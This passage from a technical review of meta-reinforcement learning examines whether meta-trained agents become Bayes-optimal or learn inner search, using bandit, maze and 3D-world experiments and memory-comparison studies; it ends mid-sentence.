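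J(π) = Σ P(θ) × (expected return of π in task θ), summed over all tasks.

A Bayes-optimal agent with P(θ) as its initial belief maximises this quantity. The outer loop cannot run the policy in every task, so it draws N tasks at random and averages the returns. This average, called a Monte Carlo estimate, approaches J(π) as N grows. Meta-training and Bayesian decision theory therefore share an objective, so designers who decide how often each kind of maze appears in training are also choosing the agent's initial belief, even if they don't realise it.

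A network can learn to make Bayesian predictions by fitting the frequencies in its training samples. If the training program runs 6,000 trials with the uniform arm, drawing a new x for each, the first pull succeeds in about 3,000 of them. The second pull succeeds in about 2,000 of those, but in only about 1,000 of the 3,000 trials that begin with a failure. A network that learns to predict the second result from the first therefore does best if it gives success a probability of 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure, which are the Bayesian answers. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as filtered by Bayes' rule. The network learns these predictions only because the program never reveals x, so it has to rely on what has happened so far in the trial.

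They call the resulting inference "amortized". Training works out how beliefs should change, and the frozen network applies the result one step at a time. Its memory acts as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the uniform arm, an ideal machine has one state for each pair of success and failure counts, so a success followed by a failure leads to the same state as a failure followed by a success. The objective doesn't require this, so a network could use several memory states for the same pair of counts, and two training runs could produce different machines that behave identically.

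Acting is harder to learn than predicting, because an agent's choices determine which data it gets. If it never pulls a bandit's unknown arm, it never learns what that arm is worth. Ortega and colleagues therefore start training with nearly random actions and gradually shift towards those with the highest estimated value.

This result contrasts with Thompson sampling, a simpler strategy that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Training an agent to imitate an expert who knows the right action for every training task can produce a Thompson sampler. At s = 0.55, the unknown arm has a 45% chance of being the better one, so a Thompson sampler picks it on 45% of first pulls, however long the trial. The Bayes-optimal agent never picks the unknown arm first in a one-pull trial and always does in a two-pull trial. Both agents adapt, but only the Bayes-optimal one considers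 how long it will be able to use what it learns.

### What the argument takes for granted

The network must have enough memory. If it has fewer distinguishable states than the task has relevant histories, it must treat some histories alike and will sometimes choose wrongly. In a bandit, histories with the same counts can share a state, which keeps the number of states low. Ortega and colleagues note that if the exact order of events matters, the number of histories the network must tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

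Training also has to find the best solution that the network can represent, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". This is hard to achieve in the two-pull bandit. At s = 0.55, trying the unknown arm first gains an average of only 0.0083 per trial, while the total from a single trial typically varies by about 0.65. The average gain would reach twice its standard error only after about 24,000 trials at this value of s. An outer loop that stops earlier could easily settle on the wrong choice, and the mistake would be hard to see in the reward curve because it lowers the return by less than 1%. Small departures from Bayes-optimal play are therefore likely in real agents, especially where two options are nearly equal.

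Finally, the new tasks must come from the training distribution. An agent that trained on the uniform arm will try the unknown arm at s = 0.55. If someone then tests it on unknown arms that all pay out with probability 0.2, it earns 0.68 per trial on average, whereas the known arm would have earned 1.1. The agent still follows the best policy for its initial belief, but that belief no longer matches the tasks. The theory also does not determine what the network does in trials longer than those in training, because its memory then enters states that training never reached.

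Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can start without anyone supplying a task distribution. They imagine a predictor with a finite memory that receives one endless stream of data from a single source. Because the memory has a limited number of states, at least one must keep recurring. If we cut the stream each time that state recurs, every piece begins with the predictor in the same memory state and the source in a possibly different one, just as every trial in meta-training begins with a blank memory and a new task. Repeatedly updating the predictor over a long stretch of the stream therefore trains it on many "tasks", each defined by the state of the source at the start of a piece. Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning and warn that designers cannot easily control what the system will learn to adapt to.

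The argument supports the view that ordinary training often meets the conditions for inner adaptation. But it proves only that a memory state will recur, and it gives no useful limit on how long this takes. A memory of just 100 on-off units has about 10³⁰ states, so an exact repetition might never occur in practice, and the argument then depends on states that are only similar. It also does not address search; if anything emerges, it is a predictor that uses its recent past.

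### When it pays to let the agent optimise

An agent can adapt without searching, so the case for search needs a reason why training would favour it over other ways of making the same choices. Hubinger and colleagues offer one using a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies down to one. The outer loop can do this narrowing in advance, or the trained network can do it when it meets a particular task.

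Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. The outer loop has P bits to spend. If it spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of optimisation by itself, the remaining P − f(x) go into tuning policies directly, spread over the N situations. The network's own x bits all go into whichever situation it faces. The best division is therefore

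x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x],

that is, the value of x for which the expression in brackets is largest.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. As an illustration, suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². A small increase in x raises the network's contribution by the same amount and lowers the tuning's contribution by 2x/N times that amount. These effects balance at x* = N/2, until N reaches 20 and the outer loop has spent all 100 bits. Beyond that, x* stays at 10.

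| Situations (N) | Optimisation by the network (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With one situation, inner optimisation hardly matters. With ten situations it adds a quarter to the total, and with twenty the total is highest when the outer loop puts everything into inner optimisation. A meta-trained agent faces a new task in every trial, so it seems natural to expect a high x.

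The result depends heavily on its assumptions, many of which Hubinger and colleagues call questionable. Tasks in a bandit family do not need completely different policies. The threshold formula handles all 90 displays of the safe-arm bandit, and any number of further ones, so the effective N is close to 1. The shape of f also matters. If building any inner optimiser requires 30 bits, so that f(x) = 30 + x², the best total with inner optimisation at N = 10 falls to 9.5 bits, below the 10 bits that tuning alone provides. Inner optimisation then gives the higher total only from about N = 11.

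The quantity x also may not measure search. An agent that pulls the unknown arm and then keeps or drops it has selected one of two policies during the trial. That counts as one bit of optimisation in this sense, but the agent need not have compared any plans. The model gives a good reason to expect agents in varied environments to adapt to the task at hand, but the case that they do so by search has to rest on other arguments.

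### Short programs and fast programs

The main pressure towards a general solver is compression. Writing down the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze has a fixed length, however large the maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an outer loop with a strong enough bias towards short programs might select the general solver even if it trained on only one maze. They think real training has some of this bias, because networks have limited capacity and tend to fit simple functions to their training data. Chess, Go and shogi are their examples of tasks with countless positions but one compact strategy that works in all of them, a tree search guided by rules of thumb.

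Critics in the AI safety community reply that gradient descent does not select for short programs. It adjusts the parameters of a computation of fixed size, which does a fixed amount of work at each step, so any work used to compare plans is unavailable for improving a direct policy. Shortness alone is also no reason to expect training to find a program. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

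Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that the outer loop has already found, and they expect the same of any system that uses far more computation in training than in deployment. They also point out that evolution could shape brains only through DNA, whose limited capacity favours compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. This difference weakens the analogy with humans, the usual example of optimisers produced by another optimiser.

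Networks' tendency to learn simple functions is weaker evidence for search than it appears. The threshold formula and the calculator of expected return give the same outputs for the same inputs, so they implement the same function, and a preference for simple functions favours both equally. To favour search, training would have to prefer programs with a short internal description, and evidence for that is much harder to find.

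The critics make an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as finding a path through random mazes. There a direct policy would have to store answers for an enormous number of layouts, and search might be the most efficient method available. Part of the remaining dispute is again about what counts as search. A program can solve a set of linear equations by eliminating one variable after another, without trying any candidate solutions. People who count every general problem-solver as a search will include this program, and so will expect training to find search more often than do people who require a search to evaluate many candidates.

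Training may not find a search algorithm even if one would perform well. Gradient descent makes small changes, most of which have to improve the return. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. For example, a planner that generates plans but scores them badly is no better than one that picks at random. A gradual route seems possible for bandit agents, because the program with running estimates already scores two arms and could improve by replacing the average reward with a better measure of long-run value. However, this could improve only the scores, producing something close to the Gittins index with no more search than before.

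Memory makes complex inner computations easier because a network can store partial results and continue working on them in later steps. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this makes mesa-optimisation more likely. They treat a network that keeps its state between episodes as hypothetical, although RL² agents already did this across the episodes of a trial. But memory can also hold counts of successes and failures, and in a bandit task an agent may need nothing more elaborate. The agents' memory could therefore support a search, but this doesn't show that training would produce one.

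Humans often act as optimisers, so a system that has to predict them may need some machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which it could then use for other purposes. If so, tasks that involve people are more likely to produce mesa-optimisers than bandits and mazes are.

### Imagining possible tasks or applying a learned answer

Some researchers see the objective itself as weak evidence for planning. The objective averages over possible tasks, so a capable agent might approximate it by sampling a few tasks that fit its observations, working out the best action for each, and choosing the action that does best across the sample. This would look a lot like planning. However, these researchers accept that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once.

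The two-pull bandit shows that such a procedure would have to account for what the agent learns from a pull. At s = 0.55, an agent that samples many values of x will find that the known arm is better in 55% of them, so it chooses the known arm if it goes by the majority. It makes the same choice if it compares average payoffs, since two pulls of the unknown arm bring 1 on average and two pulls of the known arm bring 1.1. But the best policy is to try the unknown arm first, which brings 1.108 on average. Both methods miss this because they treat x as known in each imagined task, where a pull can't teach the agent anything. Averaging over the best action in each possible task produces a Thompson sampler, which is not Bayes-optimal.

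A planner can get the right answer if it also accounts for how its belief will change. It has to consider the first pull, both possible results, the belief after each, and the best choice given that belief. Theorists solve such problems by backwards induction, starting with the last choice and working back to the first. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* reduces the computation by sampling possible futures instead of working through all of them. A meta-trained network might learn something like this, which would be search in the full sense.

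The agent might equally learn the answer directly. In the two-pull bandit, it only needs to compare s with 5/9. *VariBAD* trains a policy together with a network that infers the belief, and at test time the policy maps the belief to an action with "no planning". Bandit theory also offers shortcuts. For arms that pay 1 or 0, an agent can look up Gittins indices in a table, as *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) explains for clinical trials. For arms with normally distributed rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that a very patient agent's index for an arm is close to a quantile of its belief about the arm's average reward, roughly the highest average the arm could plausibly have. An agent can follow such a rule by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of each arm's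 average reward.

Shortcuts can even reproduce choices that seem to require a comparison of plans. In an example from Scully and Terenin, a player has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. One contains 14 with probability 1/2, the other contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. The player may open as many boxes as they like but can keep the contents of only one. If they could open only one closed box, the one that may contain 14 would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But because they can open the other box if the one they start with is empty, it is better to start with the one that may contain 18, which yields 11.4 on average after costs, against 11.3.

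An agent could open the second box first without comparing the two plans. The boxes have Gittins indices of 12 and 13, each of which depends only on the cost and possible contents of that box. An agent that had learned these two numbers would open the second box first without considering what to do next. Perfect convergence would determine the agent's choices in the situations that training covers, apart from ties, but it would not show whether the agent searches, because a planner, a table of indices and a learned formula can all make those choices.

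## Behavioural experiments: do meta-trained agents explore and then exploit?

A perfectly trained agent would make Bayes-optimal choices, but real training is imperfect. To measure how far an agent falls short, researchers freeze its weights, give it new tasks and compare its rewards with those of algorithms hand-designed for such tasks. In many of these experiments, the agents explore first and then exploit what they have found, performing about as well as the hand-designed algorithms. In others, they hardly explore at all, even though exploring would more than double their reward.

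### Bandits, small decision problems and mazes

Duan and colleagues trained RL² agents on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms, in trials of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise pays nothing. They compared the agents with algorithms including the Gittins index strategy, UCB (upper confidence bound) and the greedy algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, and the bonus shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. The greedy algorithm pulls the arm with the highest estimate. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits for four of the nine set-ups.

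| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ten-pull bandits are a poor test of exploration, because the greedy algorithm does almost as well as the other algorithms. Over 100 pulls, exploring clearly raises the score, and RL² slightly outscores even the Gittins strategy. It can do so because the Gittins strategy is optimal only for endless trials with discounted rewards, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate its indices.

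With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² falls about 5% short of the Gittins strategy. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins strategy. The network then performed as well as that strategy on new bandits. It could therefore represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find it.

The same pattern appeared when Duan and colleagues tested RL² on small, randomly generated decision problems with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. In trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 on average, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. In trials of 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think that RL² does better in the short trials because it exploits sooner. Fully describing one of these problems takes 140 numbers,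 and 10 episodes provide only 100 steps of experience, so an agent that explores until it understands the problem will have too little time left to exploit what it learned.

In the mazes, the agent sees only the view in front of it and has two episodes to find and revisit a target. Duan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 small mazes and tested it on 1,000 others. It took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. The agent had learned to use its memory of the first episode, but imperfectly, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When given up to five episodes, it got no faster after the second, and in the small mazes it became slightly slower (43.9 steps in the fifth). These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the runs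 differed greatly.

### Paying for information

An agent can do well on an ordinary bandit by always choosing the arm it currently rates highest, because it learns about that arm each time it pulls it. Wang and colleagues designed their eleven-arm bandit so that this strategy would fail. Nine arms give a reward of 1, and a tenth, the target, gives 5. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the target (0.2 means the second arm, for example). Each trial lasts five pulls.

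On the first pull, the informative arm gives an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for each of the other ten arms. But an agent that starts with the informative arm and then stays with the target collects 20.55 on average, while one that searches for the target among the other ten arms collects 11. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the target.

Thompson sampling never tries the informative arm, even with the correct initial belief, because that arm is not the best in any possible task. The trained agent's choice of it therefore reflects the later value of the information, as the Bayes-optimal policy requires. But the informative arm is in the same place in every trial, so the network could have learned to start with arm eleven out of habit. The outer loop would then have accounted for the value of the information before the trial began.

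Wang and colleagues also tried a task that requires recognising pictures. The agent sees two unfamiliar images, one worth 1 and the other −1, and chooses between them up to ten times while they swap sides at random. Its first choice is a guess. A successfully trained agent chose correctly from the second choice onwards, whichever image it had picked first, even with pictures it had never seen in training. But only 43% of training runs reached this level with the better of two network designs, and 26% with the other.

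### Unfamiliar tasks in three dimensions

These early tasks were so small that critics could doubt whether the method would work on anything else. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team addressed this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, moves around a simulated three-dimensional world, which it sees in first person. Each task has a goal, a landscape and rules about what happens to objects. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The designers can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. The system can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

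In training, AdA had between one and six episodes at each task, each 10 to 40 seconds long. The team then froze its weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, with up to 13 episodes per task. On more than 80% of the tasks, its score in the last episode rose with the number of episodes it was given. In a single episode, it did as well as an agent that had trained only on single-episode trials, so its ability to adapt did not come with worse initial performance.

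The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to human players. AdA and the humans both improved over successive episodes, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. Only the humans solved a task that requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training tasks, so what it can learn within a trial seems to depend on the situations it encountered in outer-loop training.

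How well agents adapted depended on their memory and their training tasks. Agents that could look back at stored parts of their past adapted much better than those with an ordinary recurrent memory. Training on tasks just within the agent's reach worked far better than choosing tasks uniformly at random, and a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation* describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". In a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, AdA tries different pairs in its early episodes and, once it has found the right one, fetches the objects more and more efficiently. But an agent that worked through the pairs in a learned order and skipped those that had failed would behave in much the same way. AdA's training method also includes a component that learns to predict rewards, values and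 actions up to four steps ahead, so any short-range prediction found inside AdA would not have emerged by itself.

### Why training sometimes removes exploration

Exploring pays only if the agent makes good use of what it finds, and an untrained agent does not. The ten-pull version of the safe-arm bandit shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the agent tests the unknown arm first. On each later pull it follows the result with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the two arms at random. Its expected total is

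0.5 + 9 × [0.8q + 0.55(1 − q)] = 5.45 + 2.25q.

An agent that always pulls the safe arm gets 6. A fully trained agent, with q = 1, gets 7.7 by testing, but a new agent, with q close to 0, gets only 5.45. Testing is better only when q exceeds about 24%. Below that threshold, the outer loop tends to train the agent to avoid the unknown arm. But an agent that avoids the unknown arm gets almost no practice in using the results, so q may never reach 24%. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit, the same calculation gives a threshold of only about 6%, because the target's reward is so much larger than the other arms'. Their training also rewarded random choices, with a bonus that shrank over time, which would have kept the agent trying the informative arm for a while. Both features probably helped their agent keep testing long enough to learn to use the results.

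Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in Krazy World, a grid whose squares can give rewards, block the agent, kill it or move it elsewhere. The colours and the effects of the agent's moves change from task to task, so the agent has to find out what each square does. They observed that their RL² agent consistently found one rewarding square and then stopped exploring, although a grid can contain several.

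Their remedy, E-RL², divides each trial into exploring and exploiting episodes. The outer loop does not score the exploring episodes, as in the variant Beck and colleagues describe, but the network still receives their rewards as input. E-RL² achieved the best final results in Krazy World, and it solved many of the test mazes, while RL² solved them only sporadically. The comparison favours E-RL² somewhat, because Stadie and colleagues scored both agents on their fourth and fifth episodes, after three episodes of exploration, whereas RL² had trained to earn rewards from the start. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that ignoring early rewards gives the outer loop fewer rewards to learn from.

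Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, isolated the effect of having to give up immediate reward to explore. One of their tasks is a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls, in which the first arm always gives the same reward and the others have unknown average rewards, centred on 0. RL² earned 117.9 when the first arm's reward was 0, but 56.1 when it was 0.5. Any sequence of pulls earns at least as much in the second version as in the first, yet the agent's total reward fell by about half. In the second version, four of five training runs produced an agent that pulled the first arm all 100 times and earned exactly 50.

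This failure differs from the small errors that imperfect training should produce between nearly equal options. Here the better policy is worth more than twice as much, but the policies in between are worse than trying nothing new. More training did not help. RL² trained on this bandit for 40 hours, twice as long as the method Norman and Clune propose instead.

That method, First-Explore, trains two policies, which share most of one network:

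1. The exploring policy plays an episode, and the record of it goes into the memory that both policies use.
2. The exploiting policy then plays an episode with the help of that record. Its own episode does not go into the shared memory.
3. Training reinforces the exploiting episode if its return matches or beats the best so far. It reinforces the exploring episode if the exploiting episode after it sets a new best.
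4. After training, the designers try out different numbers of exploring episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

Training therefore never penalises exploration for a low return in an exploring episode. If the exploiting policy still performs poorly, the exploring policy gets less useful feedback, but training does not discourage it from exploring.

Norman and Clune tested the method on two further tasks. In the "treasure rooms", the agent walks blindly around a grid for ten episodes, finding objects worth between −4 and 2. An unfamiliar object is worth −1 on average, but one in three has a positive value, averaging 1, and the agent can return to it in every later episode. Exploring therefore increases the expected total reward only if the agent can return to a good object more than three times. In the "ray maze", the agent can see three goals but can't tell which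 are treasures (+1) and which are traps (−1), and each has only a 30% chance of being a treasure. Besides RL², they tested VariBAD and HyperX, a method that gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and gradually withdraws it during training.

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, sure arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Bandit, sure arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
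| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ray maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the treasure rooms where exploring was penalised, RL² and VariBAD learned to stand almost still. In the ray maze they turned on the spot and earned exactly 0, while the best possible policy earns at most 0.64. HyperX's bonus for unfamiliar states did not prevent the problem, since the agent stopped exploring as soon as the bonus had faded. First-Explore's higher scores have several possible causes, because its network and training procedure also differ from those of the other methods. Each of the other methods scores lower when exploring is penalised, and this is cleaner evidence because only the rewards change.

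One limit of First-Explore is that an exploring episode earns credit only through the exploiting episode right after it, so the agent does not learn to prepare for later experiments. Norman and Clune also acknowledge that unscored exploration is risky, since the agent has no reason to avoid harm while it explores. A third limit is that the designers decide that there will be an exploring phase and when it ends. On the bandit, First-Explore's rewards jump from near zero to near the maximum after about ten pulls because the designers set the switch to exploiting at that point. In an RL² agent, the same jump would be a sign that the network had learned when to stop exploring.

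Norman and Clune suspect that AdA might also struggle when exploring reduces immediate reward because, they say, its developers noted that it always maximised the current episode's return. They did not test AdA.

### Exploring without credit for later rewards

In the examples so far, agents explore because the outer loop credits early actions with rewards from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether this credit is necessary. They proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring, will explore if the same task recurs for a while, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training gives credit across episodes. They then weakened each of these three conditions in turn.

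Their agent is Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further to read a record of actions, observations and rewards and estimate the value of each possible next action. It takes the action with the highest estimate. One task was a three-armed bandit in which each pull counts as an episode. The other was a version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent has to find a goal on a small grid with holes and earns more for faster routes. After every episode, the task changes with probability 1/n, so a trial lasts n episodes on average. A discount factor between episodes determines how much credit an action gets for rewards in later episodes. It was 0.9 in the standard set-up, and setting it to 0 removes that credit.

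The scores below are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent that already knows the task gets 1. Unless noted otherwise in the first column, trials average 30 episodes and the agent's memory holds 1,024 tokens, the units in which the model reads its input.

| Set-up | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 episodes per trial | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 episodes per trial | 0.33 | 0.25 |
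| 1 episode per trial | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | – |
| No credit across episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.41 |

In the standard set-up, the agent beat Thompson sampling on the bandit (0.61). Without recurring tasks or enough memory, its advantage over random play disappeared. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that both conditions are necessary for exploration, but their scores measure exploration only indirectly. An agent with no memory cannot use what it finds, so it would score badly even if it explored. Shorter trials also leave less time to benefit from a discovery, and even Thompson sampling's score falls to 0.09 with three episodes per trial.

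The last row is surprising because the agent got no credit for later episodes, yet it did about as well on the bandit and still tried different arms. Rentschler and Roberts ran it repeatedly on the same bandit, each time with a different record of random actions already in its memory. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform as it gained experience.

Rentschler and Roberts explain this with an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Without credit across episodes, the network should learn to estimate the average immediate reward of each arm. An exact estimate would depend only on the evidence, but a transformer's output can also vary with irrelevant details of a long, messy record. The estimates might then behave like random draws from the range of plausible payoffs, with more spread when the agent knows less. An agent that always picks the arm with the highest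 estimate would then be doing something close to Thompson sampling, and it would explore even though its training never rewarded exploration. They say this mechanism is not theoretically established.

A simpler explanation may account for much of the result. With a uniform prior, an agent that pulls one arm and gets no reward should lower its estimate for that arm from 1/2 to 1/3, while its estimates for the untried arms stay at 1/2. If it always picks the arm with the highest estimate, it will then try another one. It can therefore sample several arms without choosing at random or placing any value on information. Duan and colleagues' greedy algorithm works this way. On five-armed bandits with 100 pulls, it scored 74.8, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins strategy and 49.9 for random play. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with a variant of the greedy algorithm that sometimes picks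 an arm at random, but not with the plain version, so it is hard to tell how much of their agent's score comes from the effect they propose.

Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit would be a stricter test. The informative arm has a lower expected payoff than the others and is never the best arm, so neither a greedy agent nor a Thompson sampler has a reason to pull it. If an agent trained without credit across episodes pulled it, that would be evidence against both explanations.

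The gridworld result fits the original hypothesis better. Removing credit across episodes lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The agent could still score 0.41 because finding the goal is rewarded in the same episode, which gives it a reason to search. But it loses the incentive to look for a shorter route to use in later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest instead that pseudo-Thompson sampling becomes less accurate when the network has to estimate rewards many steps ahead.

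Even with credit across episodes, the agent's exploration was patchy. In one grid, over ten runs, it learned to avoid holes, which accounted for about 9% of its time steps in the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth onwards. But in some runs it never found the goal, in others it found the goal early and stopped exploring, and it wasted much time walking into walls.

These agents also avoided the failure of RL² in Norman and Clune's experiments, probably because of their tasks and training. Neither task has a safe option whose reward the agent gives up by exploring. The training data came from random actions, so it included the outcomes of every kind of choice, even those the network would not have made. The agents were also trained with Q-learning, which values each action as if the actions that look best will follow it. An informative action can therefore get credit before the agent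 reliably uses the information.

### What an agent's choices can rule out

A fixed sequence of actions is the easiest explanation to exclude. If the good arm is equally likely to be in any position, a fixed sequence earns the same average reward on every pull, so an agent whose rewards rise within a trial must be reacting to what it observes. This is why Wang and colleagues' bandit agents failed without the reward input.

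Distinguishing learning from the recognition of a familiar task is harder. Wang and colleagues trained agents on two-armed bandits in which the arms' probabilities of reward always add up to 1, so a failure on one arm is evidence for the other. In the easiest version, the probabilities were always 0.9 and 0.1, so there were only two possible tasks. Agents trained on these two tasks still did well when the probabilities could be any pair adding up to 1.

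An agent could do well on all these tasks without having learned broadly, because they share a simple solution. Every success on the left arm and every failure on the right arm is a point for left, and every other result is a point for right. Pulling the arm with more points is optimal in all these bandits, whatever the exact probabilities of success, because both arms are equally informative. An agent that only works out which of its two training tasks it is in will keep the same score and make the same choices. Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on bandits with unrelated arms, where a failure on the left arm reveals nothing about the right one. The agents did worse there than agents trained on such bandits. Transfer to new tasks is good evidence of broad learning only if those tasks require behaviour that the training tasks did not.

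Behaviour can also narrow down how an agent learns. In another experiment, the better arm changed often during some trials and seldom during others, and the agent had to infer which kind of trial it was in. Wang and colleagues compared the agent with the running-estimate rule, in which α sets the size of each step. The agent beat the rule with its best fixed step size, α = 0.5. When they fitted the rule to the agent's choices, it fitted better if α could differ between trials, and the fitted values were higher where the arms changed often. This rules out a running estimate with a constant step size, but doesn't show how the network adjusts its learning. Even with a varying α, the rule did not fit the choices perfectly, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that the agent was not following it exactly.

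Of these experiments, the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to study how people and animals decide, comes closest to testing for planning. The agent first chooses between two actions. Action A leads to place X 75% of the time and to place Y otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent isn't told which.

Rewards that follow rare transitions distinguish habit learning from planning. Suppose the agent chooses B, reaches X through a rare transition and gets a reward. A simple habit learner repeats B because a reward followed it. An agent that plans with a model of the task switches to A, because A is more likely to lead to X. Wang and colleagues' agent behaved like the planner throughout, although the outer-loop algorithm does no planning.

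However, an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning. It could choose A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and B after the other two outcomes. This rule works because the connections between actions and places are the same in every trial, so the outer loop can build them into the rule. Wang and colleagues suspect that their network works in roughly this way. They also mention earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard planning method. They expect more varied tasks to produce procedures somewhere between habit and planning.

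## Comparing agents' memory with an ideal Bayesian learner

In the two-step task, a planner and a simple four-case rule make the same choices, so recording more choices would not distinguish them. An agent's memory is another source of evidence. For some simple tasks, theory specifies exactly what an ideal agent has to remember, so researchers can check whether a trained network's hidden state holds the same information in the same form.

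### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) carried out this check at DeepMind in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They were testing Ortega and colleagues' theory, which predicts that a fully trained agent both behaves like a Bayesian learner and tracks the same quantities.

They chose 14 tasks of 20 steps each whose solutions they could calculate. In ten of them, the network only makes predictions. For example, the training program picks a coin with an unknown bias, and the network gives a probability for each toss before it sees the result. The ideal predictor only has to remember the numbers of heads and tails. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 1 or 0 and two with normally distributed rewards. The ideal player remembers a few numbers for each arm and pulls the arm with the higher Gittins index. (Strictly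 speaking, this is only close to ideal in a trial of fixed length.)

The networks had one recurrent layer between two ordinary layers. Each layer was 32 units wide for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits, which gave hidden states of 64 and 512 numbers. The ideal agents need to store only two to four numbers.

After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the networks and the ideal agents the same observations and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For a coin whose bias was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the total divergence over a trial fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 afterwards (medians of ten training runs). A single prediction of 0.6 where the ideal is 2/3 would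 add about 0.009 to the total.

In the bandits, several policies can be equally good, so the comparison used rewards instead of choices. The trained networks' rewards were within 0.002 to 0.010 of the ideal agent's, apparently as an average per pull. A wrong choice between two nearly equal arms hardly lowers the reward, so a small gap doesn't rule out such mistakes.

The ten runs differed early in training but ended with nearly the same behaviour. The networks also still did well when Mikulik and colleagues extended the trials to 30 steps, although the theory does not guarantee this.

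### When one machine simulates another

Mikulik and colleagues compare memories by treating each agent as a state machine. One machine simulates another if the other machine's states can be translated into its own. The translation must remain correct after every possible input, and corresponding states must give the same output.

Suppose one machine counts heads and tails, another records the whole sequence of tosses, and both use the same rule to predict the next toss. The counting machine simulates the recording machine, because any sequence can be translated into counts and the translation stays correct whichever way the next toss falls. For example, heads-tails-heads becomes "two heads, one tail". The recording machine can't simulate the counting machine, since "two heads, one tail" corresponds to three different sequences and a translation can pick only one. Mikulik and colleagues call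 two machines computationally equivalent only when each simulates the other.

A network's states are lists of continuous numbers, so they looked for an approximate translation:

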